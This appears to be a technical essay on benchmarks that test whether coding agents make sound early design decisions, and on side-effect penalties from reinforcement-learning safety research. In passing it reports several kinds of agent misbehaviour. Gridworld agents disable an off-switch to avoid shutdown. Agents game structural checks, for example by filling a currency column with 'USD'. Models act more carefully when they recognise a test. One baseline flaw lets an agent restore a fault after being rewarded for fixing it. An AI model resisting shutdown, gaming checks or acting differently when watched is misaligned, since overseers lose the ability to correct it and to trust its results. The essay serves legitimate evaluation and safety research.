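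For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 human-maintained Python projects at up to 30 points in their histories. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects, compared with 0.68 in the agents' code, and verbosity averaged 0.19, compared with 0.44. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects where they could compare the start and the end. It grew about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' programs as between sampled commits (saved changes) in the human projects.

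I would trust the difference in levels more than the difference in speed.

A commit is often a small edit to a large program, while a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small one, so the agents' programs naturally change more at each step. Newer models have also closed part of the gap. At its highest tested effort, GPT-6 Astra had a verbosity of 0.158, below the human average, though its erosion was still 0.559.

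### Whether erosion predicts later trouble

The paper's appendix correlates each measure with the agent's pass rate at the next checkpoint and with that checkpoint's cost, to test whether "erosion" makes later work fail, as the name suggests. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure of the current code | Next pass rate | Next cost |
|---|---|---|
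| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Number of lines | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion has almost no relationship with the pass rate at the next checkpoint. It accounts for about 3% of the variation in the next checkpoint's cost, while length accounts for about 25%. Orlanski and colleagues tried nine versions of the formula with different limits and weights for length, and none predicted the pass rate well. The best reached −0.136, weaker than a count of lines.

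The prompt experiments support the same conclusion, and they are more informative because they deliberately changed the structure of the code. One prompt, called "anti-slop", told agents to avoid heavy nesting, trivial wrappers and functions that do everything.

| Model | Erosion | Strict score | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
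| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

Another prompt, which told agents to plan before coding, also reduced erosion without raising the strict score. With both prompts, agents started with cleaner code, but it usually kept deteriorating at about the same rate. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last when it was given the anti-slop prompt. Neither prompt told agents to prepare for later requirements or gave them complexity measurements while they worked.

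If tangled code were the main cause of later failures, halving the erosion should have reduced them. The prompts may have done some good that their other effects cancelled out, since an agent busy tidying its functions has less attention for the specification. A correlation could also miss a real effect if the most tangled programs had easier later checkpoints. But on this evidence, the benchmark has shown only that structure and pass rates both get worse as programs grow, not that worse structure causes lower pass rates.

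Early design still matters. Leaving the currency out of the invoicing service would not raise its erosion score, because a table that stores only an amount needs no complicated functions. So nobody should treat a low erosion score as evidence that an agent chose well, or reward agents for lowering it in the hope that their later work will succeed.

### Other benchmarks with a lasting codebase

SlopCodeBench doesn't control for difficulty. If an agent fails the fifth checkpoint, the benchmark can't show whether it would have passed if it had started from better code. Two other benchmarks make that comparison.

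*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first released in March 2026 as EvoClaw) groups the past changes of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, such as a new feature with everything it needed. In the continuous version of the test, an agent works through a project's milestones in order and keeps its own changes. In the isolated version, it starts each milestone from the project's real code at that point.

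Agents scored over 80% on milestones tested in isolation. In the continuous version, where they built on their own earlier code, the best score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The milestones were the same in both versions, so their difficulty can't explain the drop, and the agents' own earlier changes must have caused most of it.

Those changes could have been poor designs or ordinary bugs, and the scoring makes bugs very expensive. It combines *recall*, the share of the required new tests that the agent gets to pass, with *precision*, which falls when old tests break:

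precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1).

The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which stays low if either is low. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. If an agent passes all 17 new tests but still has an old bug that breaks 50 old ones, its recall is 100%, its precision is 18/68, or 26%, and its score is 42%. An unrepaired bug that affects fewer than 1% of the old tests can therefore more than halve the score at successive milestones.

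Recall kept growing steadily as the agents worked through a project, while precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents could still build new features but could not stop faults from accumulating. They also traced broken tests in Opus 4.6's runs to their origins, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. About 57% of the breakage events came from logic errors, where the agent changed the right thing but did so incorrectly. The rest came from omissions and unnecessary changes. The reviewer had no category for designs that worked at first but were hard to extend, so this analysis couldn't have identified such designs as a cause.

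*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tests agents on 26 tasks with 227 rounds in total. Later rounds can extend, correct or contradict earlier ones. The code and conversation carry over between rounds, and a run ends at the first round the agent fails. An agent gets credit for a round if any of its four attempts reaches and passes it. In a separate test, the agent attempts each round once, starting from a reference solution.

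| Model | Working on its own code | Starting from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 |

Part of this gap comes from the rule that ends a run, rather than from the effect of the agent's earlier code. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each of nine rounds, whatever its earlier code looked like, would average 31 points out of 100 on a single attempt, because one failure forfeits all later rounds. Its best score from four attempts would average about 65, which is still ten points below its 75% pass rate. Opus 4.7 lost more than twice as many points, so its earlier code may well have hurt it, although its score would also be lower if it failed some rounds on every attempt.

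The rule also affects the paper's finding that agents could solve 57% of the failed rounds when they started from the reference. That share rises from 15% in the first round to more than 80% after the twelfth. If the count includes rounds that a run never reached, as the scoring suggests, many of these "failures" were never attempted.

In *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents start from an old version of a real Python project and try to bring it up to a newer one. The 100 tasks each span an average of 233 days of human development. One agent, the architect, examines the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements. Another, the programmer, implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. Most of the 20 models caused at least one regression, breaking a test that had passed, in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, completed more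 than half of the tasks without a regression.

SWE-CI can give later rounds more weight, on the theory that maintainable code makes later changes easier. Suppose one agent closes 60% of the distance to the new version in the first round and stays there for three rounds, while another reaches 30%, 60% and 90%. Both average 60%. If each round counts twice as much as the one before, the second agent scores 73% and the first still scores 60%. But the second may have been slow at first rather than careful, so a high score isn't proof of good early design. The architect also works from tests of the finished version, so the programmer doesn't have to guess what will come next.

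The four benchmarks therefore put an agent in quite different positions.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the first code | What carries over | After a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | The agent | The code, with a new conversation each time | The run continues, and the agent never sees the failure |
| EvoCode-Bench | The agent, unless the task supplies an older system | The code and the conversation | The run ends |
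| SWE-Milestone | The project's human developers | The code and the agent's working session | The run continues |
| SWE-CI | The project's human developers | The code | The architect can ask for a repair |

SWE-Milestone and SWE-CI give agents existing projects, such as scikit-learn, whose basic structure is already set, so they mostly test whether agents can extend a good design without breaking it. SlopCodeBench and much of EvoCode-Bench leave the first design to the agent. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* runs agents through 963 consecutive pull requests in six Python projects and finds that isolated tests overstate agents' abilities by up to 20 percentage points.

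The published results for SWE-Milestone, SWE-CI and EvoCode-Bench predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and current models may do considerably better. Chen and colleagues found that newer models always beat older ones from the same company, and that the gains were larger for models released in 2026. SlopCodeBench's strict score has barely changed, but it requires an agent to pass every test, so it may hide progress.

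### How much of a low score is poor foresight

Plain errors and missed requirements explain a large part of the low scores. Agents write the first checkpoint of a SlopCodeBench program without any earlier code, yet only 64.6% of first checkpoints passed even the core tests, and about a quarter passed every test. In EvoCode-Bench, Shen and colleagues classed 87 to 90% of failures as missed requirements, meaning that the program lacked something the instructions asked for.

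These labels describe what went wrong in a test, but not why. An agent that left out Rust would be labeled as missing a requirement whether it forgot Rust or had made a poor early design choice that left another language too awkward to add.

Regressions are somewhat more relevant to the subject, because an agent breaks old behaviour more easily if its early code ties unrelated things together, as when one function handles every kind of rule. But regressions also depend on how carefully the agent changes and tests the code, whether the design is good or bad, so a high regression rate is better evidence of poor maintenance than of poor foresight.

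The most relevant tasks are those in which a later request overturns a basic assumption, as the first Canadian invoice did. EvoCode-Bench has three such tasks, with 22 rounds in total. Opus 4.6 scored 66.7 on them, Opus 4.7 scored 42.9 and GPT-5.5 scored 33.3. With so few tasks, the ranking means little. It is also unclear how much an agent could have anticipated these changes.

All four benchmarks also leave out most of what makes a decision hard to reverse. In SlopCodeBench, the specification sets the commands and output format, which outside users would come to depend on. The agent controls only the internal code, which it may rewrite from scratch. Regression tests partly stand in for those users because they require the code to preserve its earlier behaviour, but the agent didn't choose that behaviour.

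In one EvoCode-Bench task, for example, the agent builds a tool that records checksums, short codes for detecting changes in a file. An early version stores them in a field named "blake2b", after the method used to calculate them. In round 10, the agent has to replace it with two fields, one for the checksum and one for the name of the method. A field named after one method is much like a column that assumes one currency. However, the tests checked output that included this field, so the narrow design presumably came from the instructions and not from the agent.

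Snorkel AI also lists a newer benchmark, LibraryDesignBench, which measures how well agents design libraries for other agents to use. Opus 5.5 leads with a pass rate of 48.9%. The benchmark tests design choices that affect a library's users, but a library that is easy to use today may still be hard to change.

None of these results separates the effect of one early choice from everything else the agent did. To isolate that effect, a researcher could write two versions of code_search that both pass the first checkpoint, one with Python hard-coded into every function and one with a table of languages. The same agent would then extend each version through the remaining checkpoints. Any consistent difference in cost or test results would come from the initial design, because the agent and the later requests would be identical.

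## How to test the judgment behind an early decision

Extending two versions of code_search would show which design worked better for the benchmark's later checkpoints, but not whether the agent that picked a design had judged well. Those checkpoints are only one way the program could have developed, and a careless decision could turn out better than a good one. A test with a single later requirement therefore measures luck as well as judgment.

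How well an early decision turns out can depend a lot on luck. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, classified 147 groups of later requirements from 61 programming tasks. Only 42 followed a direction that earlier requests had supported, while 85 depended on information that was not available earlier. If a test penalised agents for every requirement they hadn't prepared for, most of the penalties would be for requirements they couldn't have foreseen.

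### Regret before the fact

A fairer test grades a choice against several plausible futures, weighted by how likely each one was when the agent chose. The average cost of a choice *d* is

average(*d*) = *p*<sub>1</sub> × cost(*d*, future 1) + *p*<sub>2</sub> × cost(*d*, future 2) + …,

where the *p*'s are the probabilities of the futures and add up to 1. The *regret* of the choice is this average minus the lowest average of any available choice.

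Suppose the invoicing company has announced its office in Toronto, so a second currency is more likely than in the earlier estimates. The hours of work below are invented and include any extra work on the first day.

| Future | Chance | Bare number | Flexible design |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.6 | 0 | 4 |
| A second currency | 0.3 | 60 | 6 |
| An export for auditors | 0.1 | 10 | 8 |
| Weighted average | | 19 | 5 |

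The bare number has a regret of 14 hours and the flexible design has none. But if a test plays out only the most likely future, the flexible design takes four hours more, so the bare number looks better even though it is the worse choice. Drawing one future at random is little better, because the bare number still comes out ahead six times in ten.

A decision has to be judged by what the agent could have known when it made it. Somebody who could see the future would choose the bare number when nothing was going to change and the flexible design otherwise, for an average of 2.6 hours. The flexible design falls 2.4 hours short of that standard, although nobody could have chosen better at the time. The gap between the two designs is 14 hours under either standard, but judging against perfect foresight would make an agent look worse because the outcomes of its decisions were harder to predict.

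Software architects have used similar averages for decades. *Assessing Optimal Software Architecture Maintainability* (Bosch, Bengtsson and Smedinga, 2000) compares the effort needed to make a list of likely changes to a design with a theoretical minimum. The minimum assumes that programmers can make most changes by adding new components, which is several times faster than modifying old code. Real designs may never reach that minimum. Regret uses an easier standard, the best design that somebody could have chosen, which in practice means the best one the testers thought of. If an agent finds a better one, the testers have to add it to their list of designs and recalculate.

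### Branching a project at the decision

The hours in the table are guesses. A researcher can measure the actual hours by copying the project at the moment of the decision and playing out each future on each copy.

1. Save the project just before the choice, with the request and everything the agent could have read.
2. Write down the available options, the futures and their probabilities before any agent runs.
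3. Let the agent under test choose, and note which option it took.
4. Prepare a version of the project for each option. All versions have to pass today's tests and should otherwise be as alike as possible.
5. Give every version the same futures and the same implementers, which are separate agents that know nothing about the choice.
6. Add up the costs, weight them by the probabilities and work out the regret.

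The implementers have to be separate because an agent that is good at repairs could hide its own poor choice. They also shouldn't quietly replace the design they are given. Some evidence suggests they won't. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, asked four coding agents to add a function to a small web service. The agents had the same habits when the service contained no examples, but when all the existing code did the opposite, they copied it in 359 of 360 trials. The prompt told them to follow the existing conventions, so agents without that instruction might depart from the design more often.

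Before a future begins, each copy of the code needs the data and scripts that would have built up by then, such as several thousand invoices (one of them with "CAD" in the notes) and a few customers' scripts that read the third column. The researcher can then count the scripts that fail and the invoices that end up in the wrong currency, and convert both into hours at a rate fixed in advance. Most of the work of replacing the bare number comes from this data and these scripts. Without them, an implementer might add a currency in ten minutes, and the researcher would conclude that the early choice hardly mattered.

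*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, CodeThread, that already does part of this. CodeThread takes a task from an existing benchmark and empties the functions the task concerns, leaving only their names and parameters. An agent rewrites the functions until the old tests pass again. The same model then attempts the original task twice, once on its own code and once on the human code it replaced.

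Four models from 2025 and early 2026 usually did worse when building on their own code than on human code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, but in four of the 16 comparisons the agent's code was as good a starting point as the human code or better. CodeThread compares agent-written code with human-written code rather than comparing different options for the same decision. The agent also can't change the parameters that other code relies on, which are often what becomes hard to change later, and each project is tested with only one sequence of later changes.

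### LibraryDesignBench

*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents LibraryDesignBench, the closest working example in which agents make the design decisions themselves. In the design phase, an agent builds a library from a list of capabilities and two or three sample problems, and decides what functions to offer and how programs should call them. In the evaluation phase, three less capable agents from different model families write programs with the library. The benchmark has 15 libraries to design and 242 programs to write, for purposes such as reading command-line options, searching text and simulating traffic.

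Each program earns

*q*² × *s*,

where *q* is the share of tests it passes and *s* is its simplicity. To calculate simplicity, the benchmark divides the size or complexity of an expert's solution by that of the agent's program, on four measures, caps each ratio at 1 and takes the average. The expert's solution uses an established library written by people, called the production library. A program that passes 80% of its tests and is as compact as the expert's earns 0.64, while one that passes every test at one and a half times the size earns 0.67. A designer's score is the average over all programs, multiplied by 100.

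| Library | Score | Tests passed | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% | 64.5 |
| Production library | 46.6 | 85.4% | 61.5 |
| No library | 34.4 | 86.4% | 46.3 |
| Designed by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9% | 42.0 |

The share of tests passed barely differs between these libraries, so ordinary tests would hardly have distinguished them. They differ in how much code the implementers using them had to write. DeepSeek V4 Pro's libraries left implementers worse off than if they had had no library.

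To find out why programs were longer than the expert's, Orlanski and colleagues had a model, GPT-5.6 Luna, audit 810 programs that had also failed some of their tests. The model attributed 64% of the excess code to rigid or awkward interfaces and only 14% to missing capabilities. A rigid interface might always round or sort results one way, with no setting to change it, so the implementer has to write that step again. The exact shares are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Luna is from the same family as one of the implementers and nobody compared its labels with a person's, but the gap between the shares is wide.

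Some of the needs were foreseeable. Many command-line programs accept a shortened option, such as "--verb" for "--verbose". The specification required whatever users would reasonably expect of such a library, but 24 of the 33 command-line libraries didn't make shortened options easy to support. Those 24 scored 16.7 points lower than the others on problems that needed them.

LibraryDesignBench measures how useful a design is to other agents over a range of uses, which is much closer to regret than a single later requirement is. But the libraries never have to change after programs have been written for them, so the benchmark doesn't measure hardening. Orlanski and colleagues list maintainability among the things it leaves out. The benchmark also doesn't deduct points for features that no program uses, so a designer can build everything it can think of without being penalized for the extra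 code, which somebody would have to maintain.

A third phase could fill part of the gap. A new agent would have to change each library in a way the original design hadn't allowed for, and the benchmark would rerun the existing programs to count how many broke. The programs already exist, and by Hyrum's law some of them probably rely on behaviour that the designer never promised.

### How many runs a comparison needs

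In CodeThread, only one of the two starting points led to a solution in 454 cases. It was the human code in 64.3% of them and the agent's code in 35.7%. But agents given the same task twice can do different work, and Patel and colleagues ran each condition only once, so many of these results were probably due to chance.

Even a large experiment with people can miss a modest effect, and such experiments are harder to repeat than those with agents. For *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. One group added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant, and a new group then extended the results without AI. The second group's speed and code quality didn't differ significantly according to whether the first group had used AI, and any benefit from AI was at most small and highly uncertain. Repeating a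 task with the same person is difficult because they remember it, whereas an agent can restart from the same saved copy as often as the budget allows.

Running every future and weighting the results is more efficient than drawing futures at random. Suppose the time needed to add a second currency to the bare number has a standard deviation of 20 hours between runs. If this future has a weight of 0.3, a single run adds 0.3 × 20 = 6 hours of uncertainty to the weighted average. Averaging four runs reduces that to 3 hours, which is small enough to detect a regret of 14 hours. The future with no changes needs no runs because there is nothing to implement, so most of the runs should go to likely futures whose implementation times vary widely.

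Runs that share a design aren't independent evidence about the designer, because one flaw in a library can spoil every program written with it. LibraryDesignBench therefore has each designer build every library three times, and counts a library and all the programs written with it as one observation. Counted this way, the 95% interval is 48.0 to 49.9 for Opus 5.5 and 46.1 to 47.2 for the production library. These intervals cover repeats of the same 15 tasks, so they may not hold for other kinds of library.

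A test of a model's general judgment needs many decisions from different projects. In *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, Ehrenberg (2026) reports that three leading models each solved 33 tasks to a good standard, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three. Similarly, two models with the same average regret could be careless about different decisions.

### Who writes the futures

People are not very good at predicting how a system will change. In *How Well can we Predict Changes at Architecture Design Time?*, Lassing, Rijsenbrij and van Vliet asked the people involved in a large Dutch Customs system which changes they expected. Two years later they compared the answers with all 117 change requests submitted since. They concluded that a system's evolution remains "to a large extent, unpredictable", and that it would have helped to question the original requirements more openly.

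The probabilities in a test are therefore guesses, but rough guesses are often enough, as they are in the agent's own calculations. If the chance of an auditors' export stays at 10%, the flexible invoicing design has the lower average whenever the chance of a second currency is above about 6%. If reasonable experts' estimates for a decision fall on both sides of its threshold, it's better to drop that decision from the test than to mark agents against one expert's guess.

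Poorly chosen futures can distort the test more than wrong probabilities. Bosch and colleagues point out that an architect creates the list of possible changes, so it is not a random sample. Somebody who likes flexible designs will easily think of futures that favor them. To compare designs, Lassing and colleagues recommend looking for changes that the designs handle differently. This reduces the number of runs, because a future that takes the same work under every option has no effect on regret. But a list of changes leaves out the future in which nothing changes. If the invoicing test dropped that future and scaled up the probabilities of the other two, the regret of the bare number would rise from 14 hours to 41.

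The people who write the futures should work from the same project files as the agent but should not see the options. They should include dull outcomes, such as a cancelled product, and be able to cite evidence in those files for any future that gets a large weight.

### Hints and tests that look like tests

A prompt that mentions currencies gives away the answer. Orlanski and colleagues keep the tests in SlopCodeBench hidden so that the tests don't hint at the architecture. Existing code can also give hints, though less obviously. When three existing files for the same type of record used an unusual style, the agents in *Precedent or Intent?* adopted it 96% of the time, compared with 4% when the three files were for a different type of record. A payments table with a currency column might therefore lead an agent to add one to the invoices without thinking about the future, and whether it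 does could depend largely on which folder the table is in.

Written instructions can have an even stronger effect. When all the existing code used a different style, a written rule got agents to produce working code in the requested style in 59 of 60 trials, while a code example without the rule succeeded in 38. LibraryDesignBench shows a smaller effect on design. Telling GPT-6 Astra to sketch users' programs first and try the library out on other agents raised its score from 44.1 to 46.4, an increase as large as the gap between Opus 5.5 and the production library. The agent program that runs the model can change the score by more than that. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 47.5 in one program and 39.9 in another.

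A test can vary the hints it gives by presenting the same decision in three ways: with the plain request, with an added sentence saying that the program will grow, and with the full list of possible futures and their probabilities. An agent that chooses well only with the list can design software but doesn't foresee what the software will need. If an agent chooses badly even with the list, it has a different problem, perhaps in weighing trade-offs or in design itself.

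Models may also recognise that they are in a test and take more care than usual. A tiny project with one ambiguous column and a conspicuous page about Toronto looks like a puzzle. The column and the page would stand out less in a real project of ordinary size, where the agent also has several other requests that the test doesn't score. The researcher should also score what the agent builds, not what it says about reversibility. These steps don't guarantee natural behaviour, so it would help to run some decisions in both an obvious test and a realistic one, and to distrust the scores if the agent is much more careful in the obvious test.

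A model may have learned from its training data what happened next in a real project. Feng and colleagues ran their tests on each project's later public history and removed any task whose complete solution was already there. This isn't quite enough for a test of foresight, since the training data could also include a discussion of an unfinished change. The researcher could write new futures for an old project, so that training data about the real one gives no advantage.

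### Cases where committing quickly is right

An agent that always chooses the flexible design would have no regret in the invoicing example. The test also needs similar decisions where the simple design is better, to show whether the agent is using judgment or is just cautious.

Suppose the same company wants an invoicing demo for a trade fair and will delete it a week later. The request is almost identical, but the chance of needing a second currency is only 2%. If all the other figures stay the same, the bare number takes an average of 1.2 hours and the flexible design about 4, so choosing the flexible design has a regret of 2.8 hours.

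Adding one such case isn't enough. Over the service and the demo, an agent that is always cautious has a total regret of 2.8 hours and one that is always hasty has 14, so the cautious agent still looks good without having read either request. With nine demos and one lasting service, the cautious agent's total rises to 25.6 hours and the hasty agent's stays at 14. Which agent scores better depends on the mix of cases, and nobody knows the right mix for real software work.

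It is therefore better to report regret separately for the two kinds of case. Another remedy is to give credit for a matched pair only if the agent gets both cases right, as AgentAbstain does. Regret in hours is still worth reporting alongside that score, because it shows how much the mistakes would matter.

The agent should also be able to ask a person or wait, and either choice should delay the product by a realistic amount. If questions took no time, an agent could avoid every mistake by asking about every column. The researcher can count each question as five minutes and have a simulated customer answer it, using only what a real customer would know. Waiting should give the agent new information only when that information would arrive in a real project.

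### Checking structure or observing consequences

Playing out futures takes a lot of computing time. Inspecting the design as soon as the agent has finished takes less. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, called NITR, built from 21 small C++ projects. Each project comes with an ordinary request that an agent can satisfy either by a maintainable route or by a tempting shortcut. Hidden tests check the program's behaviour, and a hidden structural check looks for signs of the shortcut.

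In one project, users can filter a list of tasks, and a validation module checks each filter. The request is to let users type a filter on one line, such as "status=open, priority=3". A maintainable solution converts the line into the existing filter format and passes it to the module. The shortcut adds a second set of checks for typed filters, which somebody will have to keep consistent with the first.

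The 23 set-ups, each a model with or without agent tools, produced 483 outcomes. Of these, 175 passed both the behaviour and structure checks, and 64 (13.3%) passed only the behaviour checks. More than a quarter of the solutions that behaved correctly therefore had the wrong structure, and a conventional benchmark would have counted them as successes. The models date from early 2026 or before, and each set-up had one attempt per project.

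A structural check relies on an untested forecast. In another NITR project, an agent has to write a function that adds two numbers, for four number types introduced over three steps. One generic definition passes and four separate one-line definitions fail, because each new type would need another line. If no fifth type comes, the four lines do no harm, and if one does, adding a line takes a minute. Fixing a missing currency could take the company weeks, but both problems would get the same fail from a structural check.

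The checks can also reject good designs or accept bad ones. The check for typed filters relies partly on searching the code for particular words, such as the name of a standard function that turns text into a number. Zhu and colleagues tested their checks on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses, which reduces the risk, though a good but unusual design could still fail. A check for a currency column would reject a design that records the currency once for each customer, and would accept a column that contains "USD" in every row, including the one for the Toronto invoice.

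Playing out the consequences of an early decision can reveal causes that nobody thought to check. Patel and colleagues tried to predict which starting code would lead to success. It helped to know whether the agent's version handled bad input or errors differently from the human version, for instance by returning an empty value where the human code would have raised an error. In those cases, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.83 times as high. Differences in the size and complexity of the starting code didn't help, and all the measures together explained only a small part of the results.

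Reviewers can also judge quality with a list of criteria. Senior SWE-Bench averages the verdicts of two models, which Ehrenberg found more consistent than a single judge. Claude Opus 5 passed the behaviour tests on 62.1% of tasks, but only 34.7% of its solutions also met the standard for code quality. Nobody has shown how many of the rejected solutions would have caused trouble later. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, want benchmarks to show the long-term effects of using agents, and warn that automatic analysis of code can't establish those effects on its own.

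A judge can at least avoid hindsight. *SWE-Trail* (2026), a method for collecting training examples, shows a model two attempts at the same problem up to the point where they diverge. The model judges whether each next step was reasonable given what was visible then, without learning how either attempt ended. It then judges the two attempts again in reverse order, in case the order influenced its answer. A similar judge could review early design decisions with very little compute, but it may share the agent's blind spots. For example, if both assume that all amounts are in dollars, the judge won't object to an amount stored without a currency.

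Playing out the futures of a decision takes more resources than using structural checks or judges. A researcher could therefore do it for perhaps fifty decisions, keep the checks and judges that agree with the measured regret, and use them on thousands of other decisions. The researcher would have to play out more futures from time to time, because agents can learn to satisfy a check without improving the design, for example by adding a currency column and filling it with "USD".

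## Rewards that penalize losing future options

Tests can reveal careless early decisions, and designers can try to make them rarer through training. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The designers choose the reward, and anything they leave out of it has no effect on what the agent learns.

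A robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly will knock over any vase on the shortest path. The designers could subtract points for a broken vase, but they would then need a rule for every other object in the room. Starting in 2017, several research groups looked for a general penalty that would protect the vase without a specific rule for it. Their methods lower the reward when the agent makes something that was possible before impossible or much harder. Most of the early tests used *gridworlds*, small simulated maps in which an agent moves one square at a time.

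### States the agent can no longer reach

The simplest penalty applies whenever the agent can no longer return to its starting state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that this penalty is too crude to distinguish a permanent change from one the agent can mostly undo. In one of the paper's gridworlds, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The short route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right. The agent can push it back, but then ends up on the other side of the box, so neither route allows a return to the exact starting state. Both routes incur the full penalty, so the agent takes the short one.

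*Relative reachability* counts how much the agent has lost. A state is a complete arrangement of the agent and the objects. If the agent needs at least *N* steps to get from state *x* to state *y*, then

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *γ*<sup>*N*</sup>,

where *γ* is 1 or slightly less, and *R* is zero if the agent can never get there. The penalty is the average, over all states *y*, of

max(*R*(baseline, *y*) − *R*(now, *y*), 0).

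The baseline is a state chosen for comparison, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus *β* times the penalty.

Suppose the box world has 20 states, all reachable at the start, and *γ* is 1. If pushing the box to the right makes 2 of them unreachable and pushing it into the corner makes 12 unreachable, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.6. With *β* at 10, the agent loses 5 more points by pushing the box into the corner than by pushing it to the right. If the detour takes two extra steps and the agent loses one point for each, it now prefers the detour.

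In the experiments, agents trained with relative reachability took the safe route with every baseline, while agents trained with the cruder penalty never did. But the exact calculation compares every pair of states, and Krakovna and colleagues considered it impractical for environments more complex than a gridworld.

### Goals the agent can no longer achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with a set of extra goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, asks how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each of these goals. Let *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) be the most reward the agent could collect for goal *i* after taking action *a*. Then

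penalty(*a*) = sum over all *i* of |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(nothing)|,

and the agent receives

task reward − *λ* × penalty(*a*) / (sum over all *i* of *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(nothing)).

Suppose a crate blocks the agent's way and there are three extra goals. If the agent does nothing, it could earn rewards of 4, 5 and 1 from them. If it shoves the crate into a corner, it could earn 1, 5 and 2. The rewards differ by 3, 0 and 1, which add up to 4. Dividing by 10 and multiplying by a *λ* of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.27. Reaching the real goal is worth 1, and a detour of a few steps loses far less than 0.27, so the agent walks around the crate.

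The extra goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to produce careful behaviour. A crate in a corner interferes with many goals, so a random sample is likely to include some of them.

The formula penalizes gains as well as losses because disabling an off-switch increases what an agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. In one test, the simulation shuts the agent down after two steps unless the agent disables the switch. Agents with relative reachability disabled it, as did agents using a version of Turner and colleagues' method that ignored gains. The full method, which also looked several steps ahead, passed this test and four others.

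Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains in ability as well as losses can keep an agent from making desirable changes. For example, a working invoicing service lets a company do many things it couldn't do before, and a penalty on every change in ability would count against building it.

### Tasks that may come next

In a later paper, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the reason why side effects matter, which is that somebody may want another task done in the same place. Their reward pays the agent for leaving the world in a state where such tasks are still easy. In the simplest case, the bonus at the end of the current task is

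*β* × (sum over all *i* of *F*(*i*) × *γ*<sup>*N*<sub>*i*</sub></sup>),

where *F*(*i*) is the probability that task *i* comes next and *N*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of steps it would take.

Suppose the agent's next task is equally likely to be fetching a box or putting flowers in a vase. Each task takes two steps, and *γ* is 0.9. The agent gets a bonus of 0.81 × *β* if it leaves the vase intact. If it breaks the vase, the flower task becomes impossible and the bonus falls by half.

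The future-task reward worked even when the task itself required irreversible actions. In one gridworld, the agent had to collect two coins, which disappeared once collected, and two boxes stood in the way. A reward for being able to return to the starting state made no difference, because collecting a coin already made that impossible. Agents with that reward pushed both boxes against walls, while agents with the future-task reward went around them.

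Adding a third box and a third coin made the exact method run out of memory. An approximation with a small neural network still worked, but it left about one harmful side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

This method is the closest of the three to software development, where the future tasks are later requests. Its bonus, unlike quasi-option value, does not depend on whether anyone will learn something before the next choice.

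### What to compare the agent's work with

Of the three methods, only the future-task reward can run without a baseline. The choice of baseline affects what the agent learns to do, and each of the usual baselines has produced bad behaviour in a gridworld. The software examples here are invented.

| Baseline | Fault in a gridworld | Similar fault in software |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | A belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent takes it off the belt to stop the customer eating it | A colleague tries to delete an obsolete table, and the agent prevents it |
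| Doing nothing from the start | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt, then puts it back on the belt to break | The agent fixes a billing fault, collects its reward, and restores the fault |
| Skipping only the latest action | The agent leaves a door open, and the wind breaks a vase | The agent leaves out the currency, and later accepts the bare amount as normal |

If the penalty measures change from the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes that other people make. It can protect its score by stopping them, for example by keeping a customer from eating sushi. Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing solves this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this comparison counts a rescued vase as a deviation, since the vase would have broken without the agent.

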